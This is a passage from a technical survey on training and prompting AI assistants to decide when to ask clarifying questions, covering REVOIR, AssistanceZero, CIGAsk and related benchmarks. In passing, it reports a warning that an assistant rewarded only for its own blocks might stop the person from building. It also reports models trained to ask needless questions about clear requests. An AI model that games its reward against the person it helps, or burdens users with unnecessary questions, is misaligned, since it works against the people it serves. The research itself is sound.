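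The success rate was 73.1% when the teacher barely used its knowledge, about 91% when it struck a balance and 5.2% when it used its knowledge freely. In the running example, a teacher that knows the user wants a summary would have to recognise that someone without this knowledge ought to ask. The teacher must therefore judge how useful a question would be, so the method moves the planning from the model to whoever corrects it.

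*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proposes a remedy, *adaptive insubordination*, that relies on a reward wherever imitation can't work. The network trains a second set of outputs purely to imitate the teacher. Where these predict the teacher's action well, the main policy learns by imitation, and elsewhere it learns mostly from rewards. For a teacher that always picks a single action, the weight on imitation is p^α, where p is the probability that the imitating outputs gave to that action and α is a setting. With α = 4, the weight after "shorten this report" is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 if the user wanted a summary and 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.03 if not. Once the user has answered "a summary", p is 1 and the model copies the teacher. The method got the maximum score of 1 in Poisoned Doors and matched or beat the alternatives on most of the other tasks, nearly all of which involved navigation. It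 needs a reward for every conversation and a teacher whose choice of action is available at any point.

The method in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* doesn't need observed rewards, but the designer has to set the reward for exploring. In the paper's version of the tiger game, the expert always opens the right door. A learner that copies the expert picks a door at random and averages −45 before discounting, while one that listens first scores 9 if listening always reveals where the tiger is. The method infers from the expert's choices that treasure is good and tigers are bad. It then sets the reward for listening to a fraction k of the best possible reward and computes the best policy for an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is.

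The agent's behaviour changes with k in a way that a copied habit could not. As k approached 1, the agent listened longer and found the treasure more often, but at exactly 1 it never stopped listening. Results were similar in a larger maze, where a middle range of k values worked about as well as hand-written rewards. The designer also had to specify in advance which actions count as exploring, which is easy for listening at a door but much harder for an open-ended conversation.

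The paper argues that the problem can't be solved without this kind of prior information, because the demonstrations don't show which exploration is safe or how much to do. In the running example, a model could learn from informed assistants' replies that users like to get the version they wanted. But those replies don't show the 0.1 penalty for the time and patience a question takes from the user, so that number would have to come from somewhere else.

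## Whether reasoning before replying supplies the missing planning

The argument against prediction assumes that a model goes straight from the request to the reply. Many current models avoid this assumption by first writing out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*. After "shorten this report" alone, a model of goal-informed demonstrators gives a question a probability of 0. But if the request is followed by reasoning that lists the two versions the user might want, estimates how likely each one is, and concludes that asking first scores 0.9 and sending the summary scores 0.6, a question becomes the most likely next message. This is because people who have just worked out which option is better usually take it.

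A model can plan by writing out its reasoning if it has learned how people list possibilities, imagine someone's answer and compare options. Textbooks, memos and online discussions contain many examples of this, so the model doesn't need a transcript in which an assistant asked about a report. It can plan even though it produces one word at a time, because each word can depend on the reasoning already written, just as each digit in a long multiplication on paper depends on the working above it.

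This is correct about what a predictor can do, but what it usually does also depends on how often such working appears. Let z stand for anything the model might write before replying to the request x. Then

P(ask | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(ask | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z. P(ask | x, z) is high when z contains a correct calculation, and P(z | x) is the probability that the model writes z after this request. Suppose a model does the calculation for 10% of requests like this one, always correctly, and otherwise sends the summary. Its expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63. More skill at the calculation wouldn't help this model at all, but doing the calculation every time would raise its score to 0.9.

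Ordinary text rarely includes the reasoning that comes between a request and a reply, since few people publish it. Developers get models to produce more of it by instructing or training them to reason. Much of that training uses problems, such as those in mathematics, that include all the information needed to solve them. It probably teaches models to think longer about an answer but gives them little practice at noticing when a user has left something out.

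### Where the calculation can go wrong

A model that does start the calculation has to get several things right. Each row of the table shows the running example with one mistake and everything else correct.

| Step | Mistake | Calculated score for sending the summary | Calculated score for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the goals | Lists only different kinds of summary | 1 | 0.9 |
| Weigh the goals | Gives the summary 0.95 instead of 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
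| Imagine the user's answer | Expects "either is fine" | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Score the replies | Gives a summary 0.8 when the user wanted the trimmed text | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| Set the penalty for asking | Assumes 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In every row the model sends the summary, which actually scores 0.6, and so loses the 0.3 that asking would have added. The opposite error does less harm. If the user wants a summary with probability 0.95, an overcautious model that asks anyway loses only 0.05.

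Older models had trouble listing and weighing the possibilities. Su and Cardie had ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label questions as ambiguous or unambiguous. Many recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but most did noticeably worse on the unambiguous ones, so part of that success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. Compared with people, the models too often attributed ambiguity to two things sharing a name and too rarely to unclear scope, such as whether a question about where fighting happened in the First World War concerns a continent, a front or a single battle. "Shorten this report" is arguably ambiguous in scope too. When the task was simply to answer, even the Claude models, which asked the most, asked for clarification on at most 5% of the ambiguous questions.

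### Making the model do the calculation

A program can lead a model through each step of the calculation instead of waiting for the model to start it. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with an algorithm that simulates possible futures and chooses questions by information gain, which can favour questions whose answers don't matter. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes asking the best available question only if its value exceeds a fixed cost, a rule closer to the running example.

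Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their version REVOIR, for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It involves no training. On their question-answering task, each turn goes as follows:

1. The language model proposes five things the user might mean, and can keep or drop its earlier proposals.
2. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each proposal fits the conversation. The program rescales the ratings to sum to 1 and uses them as the belief.
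3. The model writes a reply and rates it against each possible goal. The average rating, weighted by the belief and reduced by the cost of the message, is the value of replying now.
4. The model proposes five questions. For each one, it plays a user with each goal in turn and writes that user's answer. It then updates the belief and rates the reply it would send next. The program averages these ratings and subtracts the cost of the question and answer.
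5. The program asks the best question if that has the higher value, and otherwise sends the reply.

If users can correct a reply, the value of replying also includes a second attempt after a simulated correction.

In the running example, ratings of 6 and 4 for the two versions would give the beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4. Replying now would be worth 0.6, and replying after a simulated answer would be worth 1, so REVOIR would ask. It would also ask if its belief in one version were 0.95, because messages within the word budget carry no penalty and "which version?" is short. A designer who wanted to protect users from short but unnecessary questions would need a different penalty.

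### REVOIR on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and was given the intended meaning. It also graded the final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference. The main baseline was ReAct, a common method in which the model writes a line of reasoning and then acts, here by asking a question or answering. The instructions allowed up to ten questions and said to ask only if the answer would substantially help.

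The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The small budget allows 100 free words per message for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the large budget allows 400 and 200.

| Method | Questions, if the reply is final | Correctness | Questions, if users can correct | Questions plus corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
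| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Information gain, small budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, large budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, small budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 3.85 | 0.562 |
| Answer with the reference in view | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

At the large budget, the information-gain version of the program asked over 60% more questions than REVOIR when the reply was final but scored lower.

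The differences in correctness are small, because even a model that could see the reference answer scored only 0.12 higher than one that guessed. With an intermediate budget, REVOIR asked about as many questions as ReAct and scored hardly better (0.544 with 3.95 questions, against 0.541 with 3.80). A version of ReAct that took a majority vote over 20 attempts scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR at any budget, though it used more than three times as many tokens as REVOIR did at its highest. REVOIR used four to eight times as many tokens as plain ReAct.

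Larger models benefited more. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct answers than every ReAct variant when the reply was final. The information-gain version and a rule that asks until the belief is concentrated enough came close, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

The right-hand columns show whether an assistant takes later corrections into account. A planner should ask less when users can easily correct a mistake, and REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget. Its total of questions and corrections also fell, except at the smallest budget, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The total rose for every other method. The 8B model was told in the ReAct prompt that it could commit to an answer sooner and rely on feedback, but it asked more questions than before.

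This result may be specific to small models like Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions when it could expect corrections, except with the information gain method. But it had asked very few questions to begin with, so the change could reflect a general reluctance to ask as much as a judgement about corrections.

### REVOIR on the breakfast task

The second test was the breakfast task from Patel and colleagues, where the user's preferences are hidden. REVOIR, using Llama 3.1 70B, had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask at any point. It satisfied 49.5% of the preferences of users it had never seen, with 2.2 questions per task. When given other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56.0% with 2.0 questions. The assistant trained on manufactured questions had satisfied 42.9% with 9.5 questions, and ReAct 36.8%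 with 2.4.

Since ReAct and REVOIR asked about equally often, REVOIR's gain came from which questions it asked or how it used the answers. Much of the gain depended on how REVOIR represented its beliefs about the user's preferences. The best version kept a separate probability for each preference. Another version weighed six complete sets of preferences against each other and, without examples, satisfied 33.0–36.4%, no better than ReAct. This version used the same rule for deciding when to ask, so the rule helped little without a good list of possible goals.

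REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. This may have affected the breakfast task, where REVOIR stopped after about two questions even though the penalty per question was 0.0005 and an assistant with access to the preferences satisfied 65.5% of them.

The users were also simulated. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read conversations from the question-answering task, the human verdict matched the simulated user's on 64 of the 71 answers it had accepted, but on only 8 of the 18 it had rejected. Real users would therefore probably let more unsatisfactory answers pass, making it riskier to reply first and wait for a correction. REVOIR still gave the most correct final answers when an inattentive simulated user brushed off 20% of the assistant's questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess".

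### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. Based on how often the models asked questions and how well they scored, the team infers that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

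Asking fewer questions can make sense if the answer covers more of the possible meanings. For the *Miracle on 34th Street* question, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher for correctness than those of every interactive method, partly because the grader didn't penalise length.

GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from 1947, so that explanation does not apply to it. It also provides the most direct evidence on whether reasoning supplies the planning. With reasoning switched off, it could propose meanings, play the user and rate replies when REVOIR requested each step. When the reply was final, the resulting answers were more correct than those it gave through ReAct at any effort level. Yet it rarely combined these steps on its own, even when it was allowed to ask questions and had far more room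 to reason.

An independent study of programming tasks found much the same. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three essential details from each of 419 programming problems. At every turn, the model had to either write the program or ask one question. The problems needed an average of about 1.65 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per problem without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it. GPT-5, which the team ran only with reasoning, asked 0.70.

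Reasoning seems to have helped Sonnet only when nothing was missing. With the complete problem, the share of its programs that passed the tests rose from 48.8% to 50.0%. With details deleted, it fell from 38.2% to 34.3%. Sonnet was the only model that Fang and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning, and the difference in its questions is small. The problems were also public, so a model might have remembered the missing details and had less reason to ask. But all the models passed fewer tests than with the complete problems, so memory can't have filled most of the gaps.

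### Where reasoning models do ask

By contrast, *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that models built for reasoning asked more clarifying questions than other models. It compares the questions people and language models ask in task-based dialogues. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step produced a somewhat similar increase. The study didn't measure whether the questions were useful, and people rarely asked in the situations where models did. When people did ask, they had usually acted first and were checking whether they had done the right thing, much as an assistant does when it sends a summary and waits for a correction.

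The strongest evidence of planning comes from *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), which adapts Battleship so that one player can either fire at a hidden tile or ask a partner who sees the whole board a yes-or-no question. That player has up to 15 questions and 40 shots. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o asked 14 to 15 questions per game, and Llama 4 Scout tended to ask them all at the start. GPT-5 and human players asked about 8, kept some for later in the game and rarely asked anything redundant.

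The team then added calculations done outside the model, as in REVOIR. Their program samples boards that fit what the player knows and calculates how each possible answer would change the chance of a hit. It asks a question if 0.95 times the chance of a hit after the answer exceeds the chance of a hit now. With these additions, the accuracy score of Llama 4 Scout rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and that of GPT-4o from 0.45 to 0.78, both above GPT-5's 0.72. Choosing more informative questions helped very little without better shots, apparently because the weaker models couldn't turn the answers into hits.

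GPT-5 gained no significant benefit when the program chose its questions or its shots, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something similar internally. But it didn't plan perfectly. It left almost half of its questions unused, even though questions didn't count as moves and extra information can't hurt a planner that uses it well. The team couldn't afford to test GPT-5 with the rule for choosing between asking and shooting, so nobody knows how much it would have gained from that rule.

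GPT-5 may have planned better in Battleship than on the programming tasks because the game supplies much of what the calculation needs. A player can see that tiles are hidden, and the rules define every possible board. But a request such as "shorten this report" looks complete, so a model has to detect that something is missing before listing the possibilities.

In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this noticing step on larger models acting as web-searching agents. They wrote 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, containing 463 ambiguities that a simulated user could resolve. They ran most models at their highest reasoning effort, with and without a warning that the question might be ambiguous.

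| Model | Questions asked per task, no warning | With a warning | Correct final answers, no warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 1.40 | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.64 | 1.10 | 35.5% | 38.9% |

There were about 2.2 ambiguities per task, so even with a warning the models asked too few questions. GPT-5.4 asked 0.51 questions without a warning, and a content filter blocked too many of its other runs for a comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions with the warning, but its final answers didn't improve.

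Some agents probably noticed the ambiguity but failed to act on it. At ambiguous points, agents that searched and then asked the user succeeded 93% of the time on average, compared with 57% for those that guessed without much searching and 52% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searching as a sign that the agent had often already found several candidates. The success rates may exaggerate the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask and the simulated user always had a helpful clue ready.

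In this experiment, more reasoning did lead to more detection. When ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro went from medium to high effort, the share of ambiguities it caught rose from 37.2% to 47.3%. Searching may explain why this differs from the question-answering results. An agent that reasons longer about search results can find that two films or two companies fit the description, while a model working from memory may only become more confident in the first one it recalled.

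Studies have tested whether the largest models ask questions, but the published tests of a full calculation of when to ask used smaller or older models. The REVOIR tests used Llama 3.1 and the small models in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, and those may well start the calculation more often.

Counting a model's questions would be a crude way to test whether reasoning supplies the missing planning, because a model that asks little may have little to gain from asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a more exact test, in which an agent helps someone with a planning problem and only that person knows some of the facts. A solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so the value of each question doesn't depend on a human's or a language model's opinion.

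## Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

There is a second reply to the argument that a model has no reason to ask questions. The model may not need to write out a calculation of a question's value if its training has already rewarded asking useful ones. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, the reward comes after the user has answered and the assistant has replied, and it depends on a goal the assistant never saw. The reward therefore reflects whatever a question contributed to the final reply.

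To train the assistant on the running example, a program could draw the user's hidden goal at the usual odds and give the assistant only the words "shorten this report". If the assistant asks a question, a *user simulator*, a model that plays the user, answers it. Once the assistant sends a version, the program scores it against the hidden goal and subtracts a penalty for each question. It then adjusts the assistant so that messages from high-scoring conversations become more likely.

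Over many conversations, asking first averages 0.9, more than either guess, so the policy with the highest average reward asks. If 95% of the simulated users wanted a summary, the best policy would send the summary immediately. The model doesn't need to be given the formula for the value of information, because averaging reward over users performs the same calculation. The best policy is the same as the planner's policy for these users, though at run time it only conditions on the conversation.

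Under this reply, prediction alone still gives a model no reason to ask questions, because that reason comes from the reward. Whether such training finds the best policy in practice is a harder question.

### One learner, two objectives

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, compare what the same kind of network learns from two objectives. The network has a memory and trains on many short tasks, each with a hidden parameter such as the bias of a coin. It never receives the parameter, but if it learns perfectly, it behaves as if it updated a belief about it by Bayes' rule. The objective determines how the network uses that belief.

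The first objective requires an expert who knows the hidden parameter. At each step the network pays the log loss

−Σ E(a | g) × log π(a | history)

where E gives the expert's probabilities for each action a, π gives the network's, and g is the hidden parameter, here the user's goal. Like any learner that copies a better-informed teacher, the network does best by matching the experts' average, which in the running example is Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues describe such an agent as optimal for compression, meaning that it predicts the expert's actions in as few bits as possible, but not for reward.

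This procedure differs from training on transcripts in that the network's own actions determine what happens next during training, while the expert only provides the target. The network's past guesses therefore carry no information about the goal, and it learns to ignore them, whereas a plain predictor treats its own earlier words as evidence.

The second objective uses a reward instead of an expert. The network estimates the total reward from taking each action now and then following its current policy. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the network's estimate for its next action. The network starts by acting at random and gradually shifts towards actions with higher estimates. If training succeeds, the resulting policy is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward over the training tasks. It therefore gathers information whenever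 doing so increases expected reward.

The random start affects how useful it is to ask a question. At first, even after the user has answered, the network is equally likely to send the right version, send the wrong one or ask again, so it scores 0.45 on average from that point.

| Message | Probability after training on the expert's log loss | Estimated reward at the start | Estimated reward after training |
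|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Send the trimmed text | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask which one | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

Asking looks like the worst option until the network has learned to use the answer. A network that settled too early on the best-looking message would always send the summary. Ortega and colleagues therefore reduce the randomness of the network's choices slowly, so that it has time to try options that look worse. A language model starts from a better position because pretraining has already taught it to follow a plain answer. If it did so 95% of the time, asking would score 0.85 from the beginning.

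A different difficulty for language models is that training on reward can strengthen only messages the model sometimes sends. A model that had learned perfectly from demonstrators who knew the user's goal would never ask about it, so training could not reinforce asking even where asking would earn more reward. Real models ask occasionally, and a question that appears in one conversation in twenty gives training enough to start from.

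Ortega and colleagues say both results require that the network can represent the best policy, that training finds it, and that the tasks come from the training distribution. They also consider the Bayes-optimal policy much harder to learn than Thompson sampling.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on tasks where the optimum is known. In a *two-armed bandit*, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The best strategy can be computed exactly, using a score for each machine called the Gittins index. The team trained networks on reward in games of 20 pulls and compared them with this strategy over 500 games. The networks did no search while playing, but the difference in reward was negligible. Ten networks with different random starting points all converged towards the optimum.

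The trained networks also matched the optimal predictor on tasks of pure prediction. The bandit tasks are a weaker test of whether a network learns to ask questions, though, because either machine might be the better one, so even Thompson sampling, which doesn't plan to gather information, tries both.

### Judging a question before its answer exists

Laidlaw and colleagues describe single-turn preference training as comparing conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. They argue that rewarding highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions.

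The running example shows how this can happen even with honest judges. Suppose the judges are the users themselves, and each compares a summary with the question "which version?". The 60% who want a summary prefer the summary, and the other 40% prefer the question. The summary wins 60% of the comparisons, although its expected score is 0.6 and the question's is 0.9. The question is worse by 0.1 for the first group and better by 0.9 for the second, but a comparison records only which reply won. With two possible goals, the question can never win a majority of these comparisons against the likelier version.

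A judge could instead imagine the user's answer and the assistant's next reply. The judge would then be doing the planning, and would have to guess how well that assistant uses answers.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) replace the guess with a simulation. According to M R and colleagues, the method simulates users who mean different things by the same ambiguous question, has them answer each candidate clarifying question, and prefers the candidate whose answers best reveal what each user meant. It still judges a single message, but now takes account of what that message leads to. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, point out that the resulting signal is binary, so it doesn't record whether the preferred question was better by 0.4 or by 0.01.

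Another approach keeps the early judgement but tries to improve it. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) generated 25,000 conversations with ambiguous requests and trained a model at the points where clarification was needed. One reward came from a language model that graded each question for relevance, clarity, specificity and similar qualities. The other depended on whether the output had the required sections for reasoning and for the question. Neither reward depended on whether the user's task was eventually completed.

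The trained model nevertheless completed more tasks. On MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants and trains, its success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.0's 44.1%, and its conversations were no longer than before. This suggests that good questions can be recognised in advance in this domain. But the team built the training conversations from MultiWOZ dialogues, so the questions it rewarded probably suited the test. The reward for form also favours asking questions, because a model that reasons but asks nothing may get only partial credit. At a belief of 0.95, that would push an assistant towards a question that isn't worth asking.

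### A building assistant trained on the shared reward

The most thorough comparison of these kinds of training uses a version of the computer game Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues had a person build a house from a plan while an assistant that couldn't see the plan tried to help. Both could move, place blocks and break blocks. Each action that brought the structure closer to the plan earned one point, each that moved it further away lost one, and the two players shared the total. With a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and ten block types, there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier assistance games had used around ten goals or fewer.

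The team first trained the assistant with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant trained alongside a simulated person, a network that had learned to copy human builders. PPO easily built a house when it knew the plan, but without the plan, the assistant built 0.0% of the house. Removing its memory, rewarding only its own blocks and adding a training signal for placing correct blocks raised this to 7.2% at best. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, since it may try to keep the person from placing any.

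Their explanation is that PPO had to learn to infer the plan and act on it at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early on, the clearest signal was that placing or breaking a block usually lost a point, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Asking a question has the same problem in the table above, where it looks like a bad choice until the assistant knows how to use the answer.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates the two jobs. A network with a memory takes in everything that has happened and gives four outputs:

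- a probability for each action the assistant could take,
- an estimate of the future reward,
- a prediction of the plan, as probabilities for the type of block at each location,
- a prediction of the person's next action.

A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, then tries sequences of actions. For each assistant action it considers, it draws a human response from the fourth output, adds both to the history, and has the network predict the plan again. The search therefore accounts for what the assistant would learn from the person's response, which QMDP leaves out. It scores each action using the network's belief about the plan, because the real plan is hidden.

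Training then moves the first output towards the choices the search made. This is imitation of a planner that has exactly the same information as the learner, so the imitation gap between them is zero by construction, and the demonstrations contain whatever a good planner would do without access to the plan. The other three outputs are trained on what happened in the game, including the true plan.

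| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 200 |
| Best PPO version | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| AssistanceZero without search at run time | 27.3% | 158 |

The last row compares conditioning and planning most directly. With the search switched off, the assistant only conditions on the history and picks an action, as a language model does with words, and it performed as well as it did with the search on. Training required the search to produce its signal, but afterwards a single pass through the network could replace it. Memory mattered much more, and a version of AssistanceZero without it built nothing useful because it couldn't draw on what the person had done earlier.

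Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by prediction, this time using a simulated person that combined copying with planning. For the first assistant, they generated 10,000 games in which a simulated person built a house alone, deleted the plan from the records, and trained a network to predict the builder's actions. This assistant acted only when it predicted the builder's next action with high confidence, and it built 2.3% of the house. For the second, they fine-tuned the same network on recordings of a human expert in the assistant's role. It built 2.9%, while AssistanceZero, which was trained on the shared reward, built 26.0%.

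The first result fits the argument about goal-informed demonstrators, because the builders in those games knew the plan. The second doesn't, because the human expert had not seen the plan either, so in principle those recordings were the right thing to copy. But there were only nine of them, and the team tried 540 combinations of training settings without finding one that worked well. Lack of data probably explains most of that failure, so the gap between 2.9% and 26.0% can't be attributed to the objective alone.

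Sixteen people also built houses with the different assistants, without being told which was which. For helpfulness, they gave the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5, the assistant trained on the expert's recordings 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's help than alone. They liked that the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others like them.

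None of these assistants could ask questions, and they didn't need to, because a person building a house reveals the plan with every block, whatever the assistant does. The setting resembles the shared-autonomy tasks in which QMDP works well, and much of the assistant's success may have come from inferring the plan and holding back when it was unsure. The experiment shows that a policy that only conditions on what has happened so far can be trained to make a planner's choices, but not whether the assistant ever acted in order to learn about the plan.

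Laidlaw and colleagues propose the same game for language models, with chat messages as the actions. A written task description would be the hidden goal, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task was complete.

### Rewarding a language model for what it finds out

M R and colleagues built something close to this for image generation. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate facts, removed 1 to 15 facts from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then asked a simulated user questions and wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of the removed facts that appeared in this description.

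The reward comes once, at the end of the conversation, but maximising it also maximises the total value of information, as long as the assistant makes good use of the answers. This is because the values of successive questions sum to the final expected score minus the score before any question, and that starting score doesn't depend on what the assistant asks.

For each request, the team ran 32 conversations and credited each with its reward minus the group's average. Facts that any attempt could guess from the request gave no advantage, so the credit went to questions that revealed more than those in the other conversations.

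On 78 photographs held back from training, with a user who answered every question, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the missing facts, up from 27.7% for the original model. When neither model could ask questions, the trained one did no better than the original, at 13.6% against 14.8%. The gain therefore came from asking questions and using the answers rather than from better guessing.

During this training, the assistant always asked one question for each missing fact, if the user's patience lasted. It learned what to ask but got no practice deciding whether to ask. When the team let the model decide, it stopped too early and recovered between 7 and 13 percentage points fewer facts on average. The early stopping isn't surprising, since a separate instruction governed the decision to continue and no reward had depended on that decision.

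In the human study, users also decided when to stop. M R and colleagues recruited 76 people for 456 sessions. Each participant saw a target image, wrote a request for it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant. They did this three times with the original model and three times with the trained one.

| Average per session | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
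| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in similarity between the generated image and the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The gain in the last row compares the image from the final description with the one from the participant's first request, on a scale where identical images score 1. Both gains are small, but the trained model's is larger on every similarity measure the team used, and the difference is clearest after three to five answers. These numbers don't show whether participants would have noticed the difference.

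Participants answered fewer questions but read and wrote more words. M R and colleagues suggest that the trained model asked more precise questions, which drew out more important information. It is also possible that training limited the number of questions but not their length, so the model learned to pack more into each. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer on average, which fits both explanations. Sessions were also shorter, so the extra words don't seem to have burdened people much.

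### Rewards for asking

Li and colleagues used a method called CIGAsk to train a model to decide whether to ask and what to ask. The method adds two rewards to a score for the final answer.

The first gives each question a reward based on what the user's reply reveals. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, within set limits. In the running example, the average logarithm for "which version?" is 0.97 bits, the same as its information gain, while "who is it for?" would earn nothing. Unlike plain information gain, the reward therefore gives no credit for irrelevant facts, but it still doesn't account for the stakes or the user's patience.

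The second reward depends on a label, attached in advance, that marks each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear one. When a request is labelled ambiguous, asking therefore earns 0.6 more than not asking, before the answer is scored. If the labellers marked "shorten this report" as ambiguous, a model would learn to ask about it even if 95% of users wanted a summary, though the question would then be worth only 0.05.

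The team started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. On PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables, that model never asked for clarification. After reinforcement learning, it asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones, and the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.581 to 0.795, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the label-based reward greatly reduced how often it asked for clarification on ambiguous questions. So in this experiment, rewarding the quality of the final answer and informative replies was not enough for the model to learn when to ask.

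Asking for clarification on 26.0% of clear questions is a bigger problem than it looks, because only about 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Out of every 100 questions, the model would ask a useful clarifying question about roughly 14 and a needless one about 22, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. A planner that lost 0.1 in reward for each question it asked would behave differently, but Li and colleagues' score for the final answer has no penalty for taking the user's time.

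### What can still go wrong

Training on simulated users optimizes a policy for those users. If real people's answers are less reliable than the simulator's, the trained assistant relies on them too much, and asking can score lower than guessing. Or suppose real people answer truthfully but 30% close the window when asked a question. Asking then scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it no longer has any advantage over guessing.

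Laidlaw and colleagues found that poor simulators of people produced less helpful assistants. Two of their simulated builders had learned to finish houses as efficiently as possible, without any human data. These two completed 96–97% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. Assistants trained with them helped the other simulated builders least. The best assistants were trained with simulated builders that combined planning with imitation of real people, and one such builder worked at nearly the same speed as the participants. All the human data came from 18 recorded games with five people.

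M R and colleagues simulated impatience by randomly choosing how many questions each user would answer. Training on impatient users gave no clear advantage with impatient users. Real participants stopped earlier with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already conveyed what mattered. The simulation did not model this behavior, and the team suggests making a simulated user's patience depend on how much remains unsaid.

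Late rewards cause a different problem, which is that they can reinforce useless questions along with useful ones. If an assistant asks "who is it for?", then "which version?", and then sends the right version, it scores 0.8. That is above the average for guessing, so training makes both questions more likely, even though one was useless. Only comparison with conversations that skipped the useless question and scored 0.9 can correct this. M R and colleagues apply the same credit to every word the assistant produced in a conversation, including its reasoning. CIGAsk rewards each question to try to assign credit more precisely.

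A small detail in how a method calculates credit can reverse what the model learns. Many systems compare a group of conversations that share a hidden goal, and some, including CIGAsk, also divide each conversation's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. For example, half of a group might ask first while the other half sends the summary at once.

| | User wants a summary (60% of groups) | User wants a trimmed text (40% of groups) | Average |
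|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for asking, before dividing | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Credit for asking, after dividing | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |

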